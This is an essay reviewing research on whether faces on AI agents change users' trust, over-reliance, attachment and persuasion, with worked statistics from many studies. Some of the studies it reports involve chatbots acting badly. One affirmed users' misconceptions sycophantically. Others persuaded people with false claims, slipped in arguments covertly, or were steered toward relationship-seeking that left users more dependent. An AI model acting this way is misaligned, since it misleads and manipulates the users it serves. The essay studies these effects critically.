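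Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, each between two options, and 80 are right. One group of users sees only text and another sees a face.

| | Text | Face |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 78 |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 70% |
| d′ | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| Total cost if following an error costs 5 and missing good advice costs 1 | 56 | 78 |

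In this example, the face slightly increases the number of correct decisions. But following a wrong recommendation, such as one about medicine, can do far more harm than missing a useful one. If it does five times as much harm, the face raises the total harm from 56 to 78. Ignoring the agent would bring the total to 80, so people who see the face get almost no benefit from an adviser that is right four times out of five. The face reduces total harm only if following an error does less than about 1.3 times as much harm as missing good advice.

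The fall in d′ shows that these users also became worse at telling good advice from bad. They accepted 72 of the right recommendations and 14 of the wrong ones. If the face had only made them more willing to follow advice, they would have accepted 11 or 12 of the wrong ones.

### A doctor's photograph on a diabetes app

An early experiment tested a similar question with a still picture. Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, asked 90 people without diabetes to answer 30 questions about managing it. Half were students and half were aged 64 to 83. A third had no help. The rest used a simulated smartphone app that suggested answers and showed a picture of either a smiling doctor or gears.

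The app was wrong on 10 of the 30 questions, and its first error came on the eighth so that people had time to start trusting it. They could agree, disagree, or "peek" at the other answers before deciding, but peeking lost them 30 seconds. They learned the correct answer after each question.

Pak and colleagues scored each response from 1 (disagreeing at once) to 4 (agreeing at once), and agreeing only after a peek scored lower than agreeing at once. The doctor's picture raised the average from 2.98 to 3.29 among the students and from 3.09 to 3.34 among the older adults. Rated trust rose only among the students, from 4.46 to 5.40 out of 7, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown that the older adults also relied more on the app with the doctor.

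Participants answered 65 to 66 percent of the questions correctly with the doctor and 62 to 63 percent with the gears, but the difference was not significant. Someone who agreed with every suggestion would have scored 67 percent, so on average neither group gained anything by overruling the app, and relying on it more could hardly have lowered their scores.

The published results don't separate responses to right and wrong suggestions, but the averages allow a rough estimate. It assumes that hardly anyone peeked and that people who rejected a wrong suggestion then found the right answer 60 percent of the time. (For comparison, people without the app got about half the questions right, but they were choosing from four options instead of the remaining three.) On those assumptions, the doctor's picture would have raised the share of right suggestions people followed from about 78 to 86 percent,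 and the share of wrong ones from about 48 to 59 percent. d′, which measures how well people told right suggestions from wrong ones, would have been between 0.8 and 0.9 with either picture.

On that estimate, the picture made people more willing to follow the app but no worse at recognising its errors. If participants peeked often, the figures would change, so a firm answer would need the record of each participant's choices. The photograph also showed a doctor, and people may have responded to her profession more than to her face. Testing a picture of a stethoscope as well would have helped to separate the two.

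Pak and colleagues suggest using humanlike aids where people underuse a reasonably reliable system. They cite studies in which people underused automated aids that were as accurate as the people themselves. The suggestion makes sense if the aid is reliable and its mistakes are not much worse than those people make without it.

### Following advice that is worthless

A harder test is to give people advice that contains no information. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) did this in two simulations of drone warfare. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember how it had been marked. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their minds before deciding whether to fire a missile. They didn't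 know that the robot's opinion was random, and they never learned whether they had been right.

In the first experiment, 135 people worked with either a life-sized robot in the room or a projection of one. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer 58.3 percent of the time. They were right in 72.1 percent of trials before they heard from the robot, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent when it disagreed.

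These figures imply that people gave in about 72 percent of the time when the robot was right and 53 percent when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.5. Since the robot's opinions were random, the difference must have come from the participants, who were less confident in the answers they changed than in those they kept. The robot's physical presence did not affect any of their decisions, although people rated the robot in the room as slightly more intelligent.

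In the second experiment, which varied how humanlike a virtual robot was, people trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one, although nothing in its advice justified the extra trust. But people reversed most of their decisions when any version disagreed with them, so the robot's appearance mattered much less than the fact that it gave an opinion.

*Do not fear your robot overlords*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, tested whether appearance affects how easily a robot can mislead people. Participants watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement that contained false details. The statement supposedly came from a robot that looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between. In two experiments, the robot's appearance did not change how much the false details misled participants, even when the researchers drew their attention to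 how much they trusted the robot.

Appearance may have had no effect because people who don't notice a false detail have no reason to ask whether they trust its source. Users of a language model often miss false details too, because a wrong date or dose can look just like a right one. However, the participants read the statement, and a robot that spoke to them might have had more influence.

Other studies disagree about how much appearance matters compared with performance. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis based on videos of agents, found that trust may depend less on an agent's human likeness than on how well it performs. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley (2023), in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, found that simple humanlike touches did not make people trust an automated agent more. But Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski, in *Brains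 or Beauty*, varied the attractiveness and reliability of software agents and found that reliability was no more important for trust than attractiveness. Ratings of trust and perceived accuracy suggested that attractiveness might matter more.

That result would be worrying if it also held for decisions. Users need to notice how often an agent is right to correct their trust in it, and this would be harder if an attractive agent seemed more accurate than it is. But in Kulms and Kopp's experiment, people judged advice by its quality whatever the agent looked like, which suggests that the effect doesn't extend to behaviour.

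The existing evidence is more consistent with a face making people modestly more willing to follow advice than with it making them less able to recognise errors. The diabetes app and the second drone experiment both suggest greater willingness, and neither shows that a face made errors harder to detect. Greater willingness still increases over-reliance by definition, and whether people benefit overall depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

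### Whether trust should survive an error

A face could also affect how quickly people stop following an agent whose advice is getting worse. De Visser and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust declined less when the agent was more humanlike, which the researchers called trust resilience. This effect was larger when people were more uncertain.

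The advantage largely disappeared when the agents also behaved in humanlike ways intended to repair trust after a mistake. If an agent's words can have much the same effect as its appearance, designers don't need to give it a face to get users to forgive occasional errors.

A later replication gives less support to trust resilience. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) asked 60 people to guess the meaning of 96 foreign words. They first guessed alone, received a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust and made a final choice. Each participant worked with all four agents, whose reliability fell from 100 percent to 67.5, then 50, then 0.

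Trust declined differently for different agents, but Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. Participants had an average of six words for each combination of agent and reliability, which gave them little time to form a view of each one. Trust might decline more slowly if people had longer to build it.

Losing trust more slowly can be an advantage, because one error is weak evidence against an adviser with a good record. Suppose a user initially thinks an agent is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or poor (right half the time). After nine right answers and one wrong one, the odds are about 40 to 1 that the agent is good. Abandoning it at that point would be a mistake, and a face that prevented this would help.

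Each further error divides those odds by five. After three more in a row, the odds are about 3 to 1 that the agent is poor, and the user would be right to stop trusting it. A face that slowed the loss of trust after every error would therefore help the user after the first error but harm them by the fourth. In the experiments by de Visser and colleagues and by Hapsari and colleagues, the advice kept getting worse, so people who kept trusting the adviser would eventually have followed it when it no longer deserved their trust.

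Faces don't always slow the loss of trust. In a test by Mücksch and colleagues, a virtual human lost more trust after errors than a point-and-click interface did. Customers were more forgiving of celebrity avatars than of unknown ones. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human AI Undermine Trust* suggests that trust may fall more sharply when people think an AI can act on its own account, because failure then feels more like betrayal. A face might contribute to that impression, but so might behaviour such as booking flights without asking.

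*Anthropomorphic Interfaces on Automation Trust, Dependence, and Performance* (Pak, 2015) describes a study in which younger and older adults read about diabetes apps with agents that differed in apparent age, gender and record of reliability. Reliability influenced trust the most, but gender also mattered in some conditions. People trusted young-looking female agents less than young-looking male ones when reliability was only 45 percent, and older-looking female agents less than older-looking male ones when it was 70 percent.

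Pak recommended a younger male agent when keeping users' trust in imperfect automation is crucial, because trust in this agent fluctuated less. This looks like bad advice for an app that is right 45 percent of the time. An app should not lose trust because it shows a woman's face instead of a man's, but a designer could make trust fairer without making it less responsive to errors. Participants only rated their trust in written scenarios, so it is unknown which app they would have followed.

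### Two versions of one adviser

People reveal more about whom they trust when they have to choose between two advisers who disagree. *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars* (de Souza Cardoso, Schleising et al., 2026) describes such a test. Twenty-one people wore headsets that showed the real room with two avatars added to it. They had three minutes to switch off a device that flashed, vibrated and beeped, and the avatars gave them conflicting instructions.

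One avatar was a computer-modelled character, and the other was a volumetric avatar, which software builds from depth-camera recordings of a real person. The same actor performed both, and they had matching expressions and similar voices. At three points the avatars' instructions conflicted, for example over whether to remove the yellow cable or the red one.

After the task, participants rated both avatars' ability at 4.5 out of 7 on average. Their ratings of benevolence, integrity and overall trust didn't differ significantly either. From these questionnaires alone, participants might seem to have calmly weighed the advice of two equally good advisers.

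The 19 usable recordings show people acting hurriedly. Most opened both boxes when the avatars disagreed about which to open, and eight removed both cables when the avatars disagreed about which to remove. Of the 11 who removed only one cable, seven followed the modelled character and four followed the volumetric avatar. Of the 14 who completed the last step, six followed the character and eight followed the volumetric avatar.

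The order in which the avatars spoke seems to have mattered more than their appearance. De Souza Cardoso and colleagues report that people followed the first instruction they heard in 65 percent of the conflicts. That percentage counts three conflicts for each of the 19 people, although five people never completed the last step. Without those five missing choices, it is about 71 percent.

Neither avatar had a clear advantage in the trust ratings or in people's choices. People also hedged and acted on whatever they heard first, which the ratings didn't capture. Because the two avatars earned similar ratings, we can't tell from this study whether people would have followed a more trusted one more often. The sample was large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.64 standard deviations or more, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of appearance.

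The experiment also did not measure over-reliance. Both sets of instructions would have switched off the device, so neither avatar gave wrong advice, and people who hedged lost little except time. A version in which one cable stopped the device and the other set off the alarm would show whether people can tell a good adviser from a bad one under pressure. Adding a third adviser with only a voice would show whether the faces had any effect.

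### Planted errors in language-model answers

Researchers have begun to plant errors in language models' answers to measure over-reliance in realistic tasks. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), participants completed three kinds of timed task with a language model and a search engine beside the task on the screen. The experimenters inserted plausible misinformation into the model's answers and measured how much of it appeared in or influenced the participants' final work.

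This test is demanding because nobody tells participants which answers to doubt, and they have to decide for themselves whether to look anything up. The agent had no face. A study that gave it a voice in some sessions and the same voice with a face in others would show whether a face makes people accept more of the misinformation or check less of it.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of warmth in chatbots, participants who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's first answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Digital literacy and scepticism about the chatbot's abilities helped people reach the correct answer when the first answer was wrong.

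If a face raised trust in the same general way, it would reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, as the doctor's picture seems to have done. But the experimenters compared participants who already differed in trust rather than changing anyone's trust, so using a friendly face to raise a sceptic's trust might not make that person behave like someone who already trusted chatbots.

A chatbot's wording can greatly affect over-reliance even when it has no face. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025), novices worked on a complex problem-solving task with one of two chatbots. One was highly sycophantic and endorsed their misconceptions, while the other corrected them. People relied on unhelpful responses in 47.4 percent of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3 percent with the other. Only the chatbot that corrected them significantly improved their performance.

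Participants nevertheless rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71 percent did not notice the sycophancy. The students' complaints in the Singapore study raised the possibility that a face makes sycophancy easier to notice. To test this, an experimenter could show each of Bo's two chatbots with and without a face and count how often people keep their misconceptions.

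Tests of medical avatars still tend to measure trust without checking whether users notice mistakes. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025) showed 165 adults in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States videos of a virtual human answering questions about hip surgery and delirium. Trust averaged 3.92 on a 0-to-6 scale when people imagined being the patient and 4.31 when they imagined being a patient's relative. The videos contained no planted errors, and there was no version without the virtual human.

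The virtual human wears a Dutch hospital's uniform and stands in front of the hospital's logo, which the designers intended to increase trust. When words in a patient's question match the hospital's brochure, the software gives the brochure to the language model with instructions to use it in the answer. Otherwise the model answers from its general knowledge, although this did not happen in the videos. Answers based on the brochure deserve more trust, but the patient would see the same uniform and logo with both kinds of answer.

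## Whether faces deepen emotional attachment

Attachment to a virtual human takes weeks to form, so a patient who watches one video about hip surgery has no time to develop it. The clearest sign of attachment is distress at losing the agent, so researchers have to let people use an agent for weeks and then take it away. They have done this several times, but hardly ever with groups that differed only in whether the agent had a face.

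Psychologists also disagree about whether these bonds are attachment in the full sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but think the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. Most research measures milder signs, such as liking an agent, wanting to see it again or feeling sad when a conversation ends.

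### Which parts of a bond need a picture

An avatar can appear to look users in the eye, which may make them feel noticed in a way that a typed message can't. But *If I Can See You* (Chen, Zhan and Jin, 2026) cites research in which people felt uncomfortable when virtual humans held their gaze or came too close.

An animated face can respond while the user is still speaking, for example by looking concerned, whereas a text-only agent can write that it is sorry only after the user has sent a message.

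A stable identity can come from a name and a manner of speaking as well as from a face. Chen and Zhan's team asked 17 people who had close relationships with AI companions to imagine them appearing nearby through mixed-reality glasses. One participant said that keeping the same appearance "creates that closeness". Another thought a fixed face would limit his imagination, because with a voice alone he could make up the rest. A woman in a romantic relationship with her companion pictured it in her car as a ball of blue flame that pulsed when it talked.

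People can also imagine a face for an AI that doesn't display one. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, describes Vera, a 44-year-old who began using AI for tasks such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. She is now in a romantic relationship with Theodore, a customised version of the chatbot Claude that describes itself as having brown eyes that turn amber in some lights.

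Remembering past conversations doesn't require an avatar, and it may matter less than designers expect. For *Beyond Human Bonds*, Dogruel (2026) interviewed 12 users of the companion app Replika. They knew that the app forgot things, but this did little to hold back their relationships with it.

### A month with Laura

*Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, by Bickmore and Picard, reports the best-known long-term experiment, which is about 20 years old. They used the term "relational agent" for software designed to build a lasting social and emotional relationship with its user. Theirs, Laura, was an animated exercise coach who talked to people on their home computers for about ten minutes a day over 30 days. She spoke aloud, and users replied by choosing phrases from a menu.

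Bickmore and Picard randomly assigned 101 people to a relational Laura, a non-relational Laura or no Laura, and 89 finished the month. Everyone recorded their exercise, wore a pedometer and could read the same educational pages. The relational Laura also made small talk, joked, sympathised, addressed users as friends and referred back to earlier conversations. She gestured and nodded more, and appeared closer to the screen. The non-relational Laura had the same face and gave the same kind of coaching, but lacked most of these features.

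The comparison therefore tests friendly behaviour, most of it verbal, and can't show what the face contributed. A text-only coach could have made nearly all of Laura's small talk.

Bickmore and Picard measured the bond with part of a questionnaire that psychotherapists use to assess how far they and their clients like and trust each other. By day 27, users rated their bond with the relational Laura at 4.64 out of 7 and with the non-relational one at 4.33, a modest difference. The reported one-sided p-value is 0.01, but a simple comparison of the published averages and standard deviations gives about 0.11. The original analysis may have adjusted for something else.

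Participants' behavior at the end of the study is more convincing. In the last session they could say goodbye with "Bye" or with "Take care Laura, I'll miss you". Among those with the relational Laura, 69 percent chose the affectionate goodbye, compared with 35 percent of those with the other version (p = 0.004). After a month of friendly chat, some may have chosen it out of politeness. But the relational group also had a stronger desire to keep working with Laura, both on the last day and two weeks later, and three of them pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running.

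The stronger bond did not lead to more exercise. All three groups became more active during the month and less active afterwards, with no significant differences between them. Two weeks after Laura was removed, 63 percent of those who had completed the study were no more active than when they started, and the drop was sharpest in the relational group.

Among participants who were inactive at the start, those with either version of Laura exercised for at least 30 minutes on 5.66 days of the final week, compared with 3.36 days in the control group, which did not have her. Bickmore and Picard chose this subgroup only after finding that many participants were already active, so the result needs confirming. It also suggests that the daily conversations with a coach produced the benefit, since the relational Laura had no clear advantage over the other version.

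### The same agent with and without a face

A smaller experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the face. Bickmore and Mauer (2006), in *Modalities for Building Relationships with Handheld Computer Agents*, gave 12 students four versions of an agent on a handheld computer. All four displayed their words as text. They differed in having no picture, a still picture, an animated face, or the animated face with recorded sounds such as "uh huh". Each student talked with every version for five minutes, in varying order. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

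| Rating | Text only | Still picture | Animated face | Animated face with sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.19 | 4.03 |
| Seemed to care about the user | 2.67 | 2.67 | 3.58 | 2.92 |
| Credibility of its health information | 4.74 | 4.66 | 4.82 | 4.79 |
| User's wish to continue | 2.75 | 2.83 | 3.42 | 3.17 |

The differences in bond (p = 0.008) and caring (p < 0.05) were statistically significant. Bickmore and Mauer also conclude that people found health information more credible from an animated agent, but the ratings hardly differ and the paper does not mark the difference as significant.

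The still picture added almost nothing to the bond, so movement seems to have mattered more than having a picture at all. Animation raised the bond score by about 0.6 points over the still picture, twice the difference that Laura's friendly behaviour made over a month. I wouldn't conclude that faces matter twice as much as friendliness, because the students tried all four versions in a row, which makes differences stand out, and a moving face on a handheld computer was a novelty in 2006. Five minutes with an agent is also far too short to produce distress at losing it.

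### Relational agents in health care

Researchers have since built relational agents for many kinds of patient. *The Atrial Fibrillation Health Literacy Information Technology Trial* describes an animated counsellor for people with an irregular heartbeat. The team had previously used such agents to prepare patients for leaving hospital. A bond with the counsellor could serve a medical purpose if it keeps patients coming back for help with sticking to their treatment.

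*Evidence of Efficacy of the My Personal Health Guide Mobile Phone App* reports one of the larger benefits, from a trial with young African American men who have sex with men and were taking medication for HIV. After a month, those who received a relational-agent app had nearly four times the odds of taking at least 80 percent of their medication, compared with those who received an app about food safety. Four times the odds means fewer than four times as many people. If half the control group had reached that level, for example, it would mean 80 percent of the other group did. The effect is still large, but the control app had different content as well as no agent, so reminders and information about HIV could explain much of it.

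Results elsewhere are less clear. In six of the ten randomised trials in *Promoting Physical Activity Through Conversational Agents*, a systematic review, people with a conversational agent did better than a control group on at least one measure of activity. One of the other four trials compared an embodied agent with a text-only chatbot, and low adherence limited the usefulness of both. *Embodied Conversational Agents in Clinical Psychology* describes initial evidence, from pilot studies averaging about 20 participants, that relational agents helped people with schizophrenia take their medication.

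Chaudhry and Islam (2022), in *A Mobile Application-Based Relational Agent as a Health Professional for COVID-19 Patients*, summarise a trial with 95 people in which talking to an animal avatar reduced loneliness, depression and falls during a hospital stay. Human staff wrote the avatar's replies with help from software, so patients may have been comforted partly by a person's attention, and an automated avatar might not have had the same effect.

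The review *Interventions that have potential to help older adults living with social frailty* describes two small studies of automated agents and loneliness in older adults. One study with 21 people found no change, and another with 12 found an improvement. An exploratory comparison in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* suggests that physical robots may ease loneliness somewhat more than other conversational agents. The reviewers say it remains unclear which features create a sense of companionship.

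### How much attachment develops without a face

Two large trials measured the effects of text and voice chatbots without faces. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

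The results indicate that humanlike features do not always deepen attachment. For a given amount of use, the engaging voice produced the least emotional dependence, which the researchers measured as distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. On a five-point scale, dependence was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice than with text, and 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice. Voice users were also very slightly less lonely. People disclosed more in text, and Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private and leaves users free to imagine whatever personality suits them.

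Those comparisons hold daily use constant, which could hide some of the voice's effect. People spent 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text, though some of the difference may be because listening is slower than reading. If a voice keeps people talking for longer, and longer use increases dependence, adjusting for time leaves that harm out of the estimate. The neutral voice's advantages also faded with heavy use, when its users socialised less and had more problematic use than text users.

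Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Fang and colleagues did not randomly assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Participants on average became slightly less lonely over the month, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the drop.

For faces, the trial is mainly a reason not to assume that a more humanlike agent creates more dependence. It can't show that a face is harmless, because the chatbot also said different things in voice and text, and a face might affect users in ways that a voice does not, such as through eye contact.

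In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the agent's personality instead. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the language model Llama 3.1 70B for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity along a learned direction, called a steering vector, to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking. Its replies ranged from cold and formal to ones that joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user's life.

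Sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the relationship-seeking versions than with the cold ones. People who used the relationship-seeking versions also wanted future AI companionship more, by about the same amount, and saw the model as more of a friend. But these versions' advantage in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the most effusive version put people off.

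People easily noticed when the model remembered past conversations, but this memory made little difference to their attachment. They thought the warmer versions were more tailored to them even without a memory, so an agent can seem to know its user without remembering anything or having a face.

### Companions with animated bodies

Many companion apps already have avatars. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) notes that xAI added 3D animated characters to its Grok app for subscribers in July 2025. Replika combines a customisable avatar with memory, a consistent personality and rewards for frequent use, and roughly half its users have designated their companion a romantic partner, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026).

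Surveys and interviews of existing users can't show whether avatars make people attached. Someone who subscribes to xAI's animated character Ani probably wanted a companion already, and people who grow attached to Replika may then spend more time dressing its avatar. Random assignment can settle the question only if the avatar is what researchers vary. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that assigned people to three weeks of either Replika or word games. That design removes self-selection, but it tests the conversation, memory and avatar together.

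Users' grief when a companion changes suggests that personality matters a great deal. In early 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play, which changed what the companions would say but not how they looked. Users reported grief comparable to that at the end of a human relationship, and keeping the same face did not preserve the relationship for them. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a newer study in which some users also grieved after a company updated their companion's personality. Changing the face but keeping the personality might cause grief too, and one of Chen's participants worried that a changed appearance would not give him the same feelings.

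Research on companion users also points to factors other than appearance. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), 110 companion users talked once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot that the researchers had built. The psychological effects depended most on how engaged the users were, how strongly they felt a one-sided relationship with the chatbot, and how much they thought it could act on its own.

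The people Chen's team interviewed expected a body to deepen their bonds with AI companions. One thought that users who only hear a voice stay aware that they are not talking to a human, whereas users who see a companion might come to believe they no longer need human help. Another said switching to a different AI might feel like cheating. These are informed guesses from people who were imagining the experience. Most were men, and the researchers recruited them from online companion communities. A direct test would randomly assign Muse users to the same voice with or without the avatar for a month, then withdraw the agent and measure how much they missed it.

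### When a bond serves the user

Attachment, like trust, can be warranted or unwarranted. A fair test is whether a stronger bond makes users better off by their own standards, and whether those benefits outweigh the distress of losing the agent. Fondness alone doesn't show that attachment is warranted, because users also grow fonder of agents that do them no good.

By this standard, the HIV app served its users well if their bond with the agent helped them take their medication. Comfort also counts, so a frightened patient who feels less alone for a night has benefited even if nothing else changes. The relational Laura is a weaker case because people liked her more without exercising more. In interviews, some participants said they enjoyed talking to her, while others disliked the animated conversations. One did not mind not knowing whether Laura had feelings, saying "it worked for me and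 I'm happy".

The relationship-seeking model in the British trial did worse. Users' moods improved slightly after conversations, but the benefit shrank with repetition. After four weeks, their emotional and social health was no better than that of people with the colder versions, yet they were sadder when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Because each trend can only rise or fall, some people would fit this pattern by chance, so the difference between groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warmer version instead of a colder one.

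A provider's interests match the user's while the agent is helping, but diverge when the user would be better off using it less. For example, the relational version of Laura ended a session by asking when she and the user could "get together again". That question supports a daily habit in a 30-day exercise programme, but it supports the company's revenue in an app that earns more from heavy users. Bickmore and Picard suggested weaning users off their coach gradually to prevent relapse, though they added that there might be no reason to stop using such a cheap system. If a face made switching to a rival feel like cheating, it would help the provider keep its customers even when the rival was better.

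The provider can also change or discontinue the companion. *Alignment Is Not Enough* proposes that companies tell users when a product is designed to create attachment, and support them before changing its personality. Companion laws now address some of this.

Lonely and distressed people probably stand to gain and lose the most from such a bond. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes research in which socially isolated and distressed Replika users could form attachment bonds when the chatbot gave them emotional support. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that the Replika users interviewed felt relief from loneliness and anxiety, but that a third of all interviewees, who included ChatGPT users, had suffered more serious distress from their interactions with AI. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who had used companion chatbots before and people who trusted the chatbot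 more became more dependent, while those with stronger attachment tendencies became lonelier. These findings were exploratory, and none concerned a face.

Loneliness and chatbot use may reinforce each other. Moen (2026) describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. The source, *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, is a summary on an app company's website.

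There is little evidence that lonely people respond more strongly to faces in particular. In *Positive emotional responses to anthropomorphic virtual learning assistants among university students*, humanlike visual features increased social presence more among lonelier students, who then felt more positive emotions. But an earlier study found that loneliness made no significant difference to attitudes towards humanlike technology. Positive feelings about a learning assistant are also very different from dependence on a companion. The British trial recruited only adults, which leaves a gap in the evidence on teenagers, even though Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70 percent of American teenagers use AI for companionship.

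## Whether a face makes an AI more persuasive or manipulative

An agent that users confide in and would miss is well placed to influence them. They may welcome some of that influence, as when a coach persuades a reluctant user to see a doctor. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes persuasion as deliberate influence on beliefs or behaviour, usually through language and without coercion. This definition covers the coach, but also a salesman who looks hurt when a customer tries to leave.

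Many philosophers distinguish persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Persuasion by reasons gives a person considerations to weigh, while manipulation changes her choice through a cue or weakness that she would not accept as grounds for the choice if she understood what was happening. For example, a customer swayed by a salesman's expression would hardly call it a reason to buy the shoes.

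An avatar's face can be used to persuade or to manipulate. If it shows a patient how to bend a stiff knee, it informs her. A worried look when she mentions chest pain also informs her, as long as the software shows it because chest pain can be serious, not to sell insurance. A company that borrows a film star's face to sell a useless skin cream exploits the halo effect, which few buyers would call a good reason to buy it. A pleasant face that only makes conversation easier doesn't push anyone towards a particular choice.

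Emotional appeals can be fair. Fear, for example, is a sensible response to the facts about smoking. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) compares how language models write when researchers ask them to persuade rationally or emotionally, but neither style guarantees honesty, and even a page of statistics can mislead. Users can also choose to be influenced by a face, as when a woman picks a stern-looking avatar because it gets her out of bed for a run.

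Under this definition, wearing a suit to a meeting isn't manipulation, because the other people there can see the suit and allow for its effect. They can't do that with a cue that works only while it goes unnoticed. The definition also doesn't require a bad motive. A company could test a thousand faces, keep the one that sold the most subscriptions, and end up manipulating its customers without any employee intending to.

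### How persuasive AI is without a face

Most large experiments on AI persuasion use typed conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal out of 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The models raised agreement by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. Elite competitive debaters raised it by about 10 points, even after studying the AI that had outperformed them.

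The AI's advantage seems to have come from saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human length and typing speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. People rated the slower AI as more humanlike, by 7.5 points out of 100, but this did not make up for saying less.

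Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (0.05). Nobody would knowingly base a decision on a false claim, so persuading people with false claims is manipulation, and an AI can do it through text alone.

Typed conversations also affect behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. In a charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

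It is less clear how long the effects last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message, and 36 to 42 percent of one model's effect remained a month later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, an initial effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested an assistant that subtly introduced arguments about universal basic income while participants used it for ordinary purposes. After eight weeks, their views had hardly changed, whereas a single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

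If an AI persuades by making many claims, speaking could make it less persuasive than writing. A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say at an ordinary 150 words a minute, and most people can read it faster. An avatar that keeps its turns short would make fewer claims in the same time, so it would be as persuasive as text only if its face and voice made up the difference.

### Avatars and voices compared with text

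The most direct test is a study of shopping, *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026). It randomly assigned 576 Americans to one of four speaking avatars, a text chatbot or no conversation. The avatars were an ordinary woman, a beluga whale, and likenesses of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson. All five agents had the same facts about packaging, and each conversation lasted at least five minutes.

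Before and after, participants chose between two equally priced products, one with less packaging, in four categories such as shampoo and snacks. The table shows the average changes, unadjusted for differences between the groups, and how credible people found each agent.

| Group | Change in low-packaging choices (out of 4) | Change in environmental attitudes (1–7 scale) | Agent's credibility (1–7 scale) |
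|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary woman | +0.94 | +0.29 | 4.69 |
| Beluga whale | +1.00 | +0.61 | 5.32 |
| Greta Thunberg | +1.07 | +0.52 | 4.74 |
| Emma Watson | +0.89 | +0.34 | 5.00 |
| Text chatbot | +0.62 | +0.20 | 4.69 |
| No conversation | +0.57 | +0.27 | n/a |

The fairest comparison is between the ordinary woman and the text chatbot, because neither had a famous or unusual identity and their instructions were similar. After adjustment, people who spoke to the woman chose 0.40 more low-packaging products than the chatbot's users (margin of error 0.10 to 0.67), or about one extra product for every two or three people. Their attitudes did not change significantly more than the chatbot users' did, and none of the agents made people significantly more willing to donate to a climate cause than people who had no conversation.

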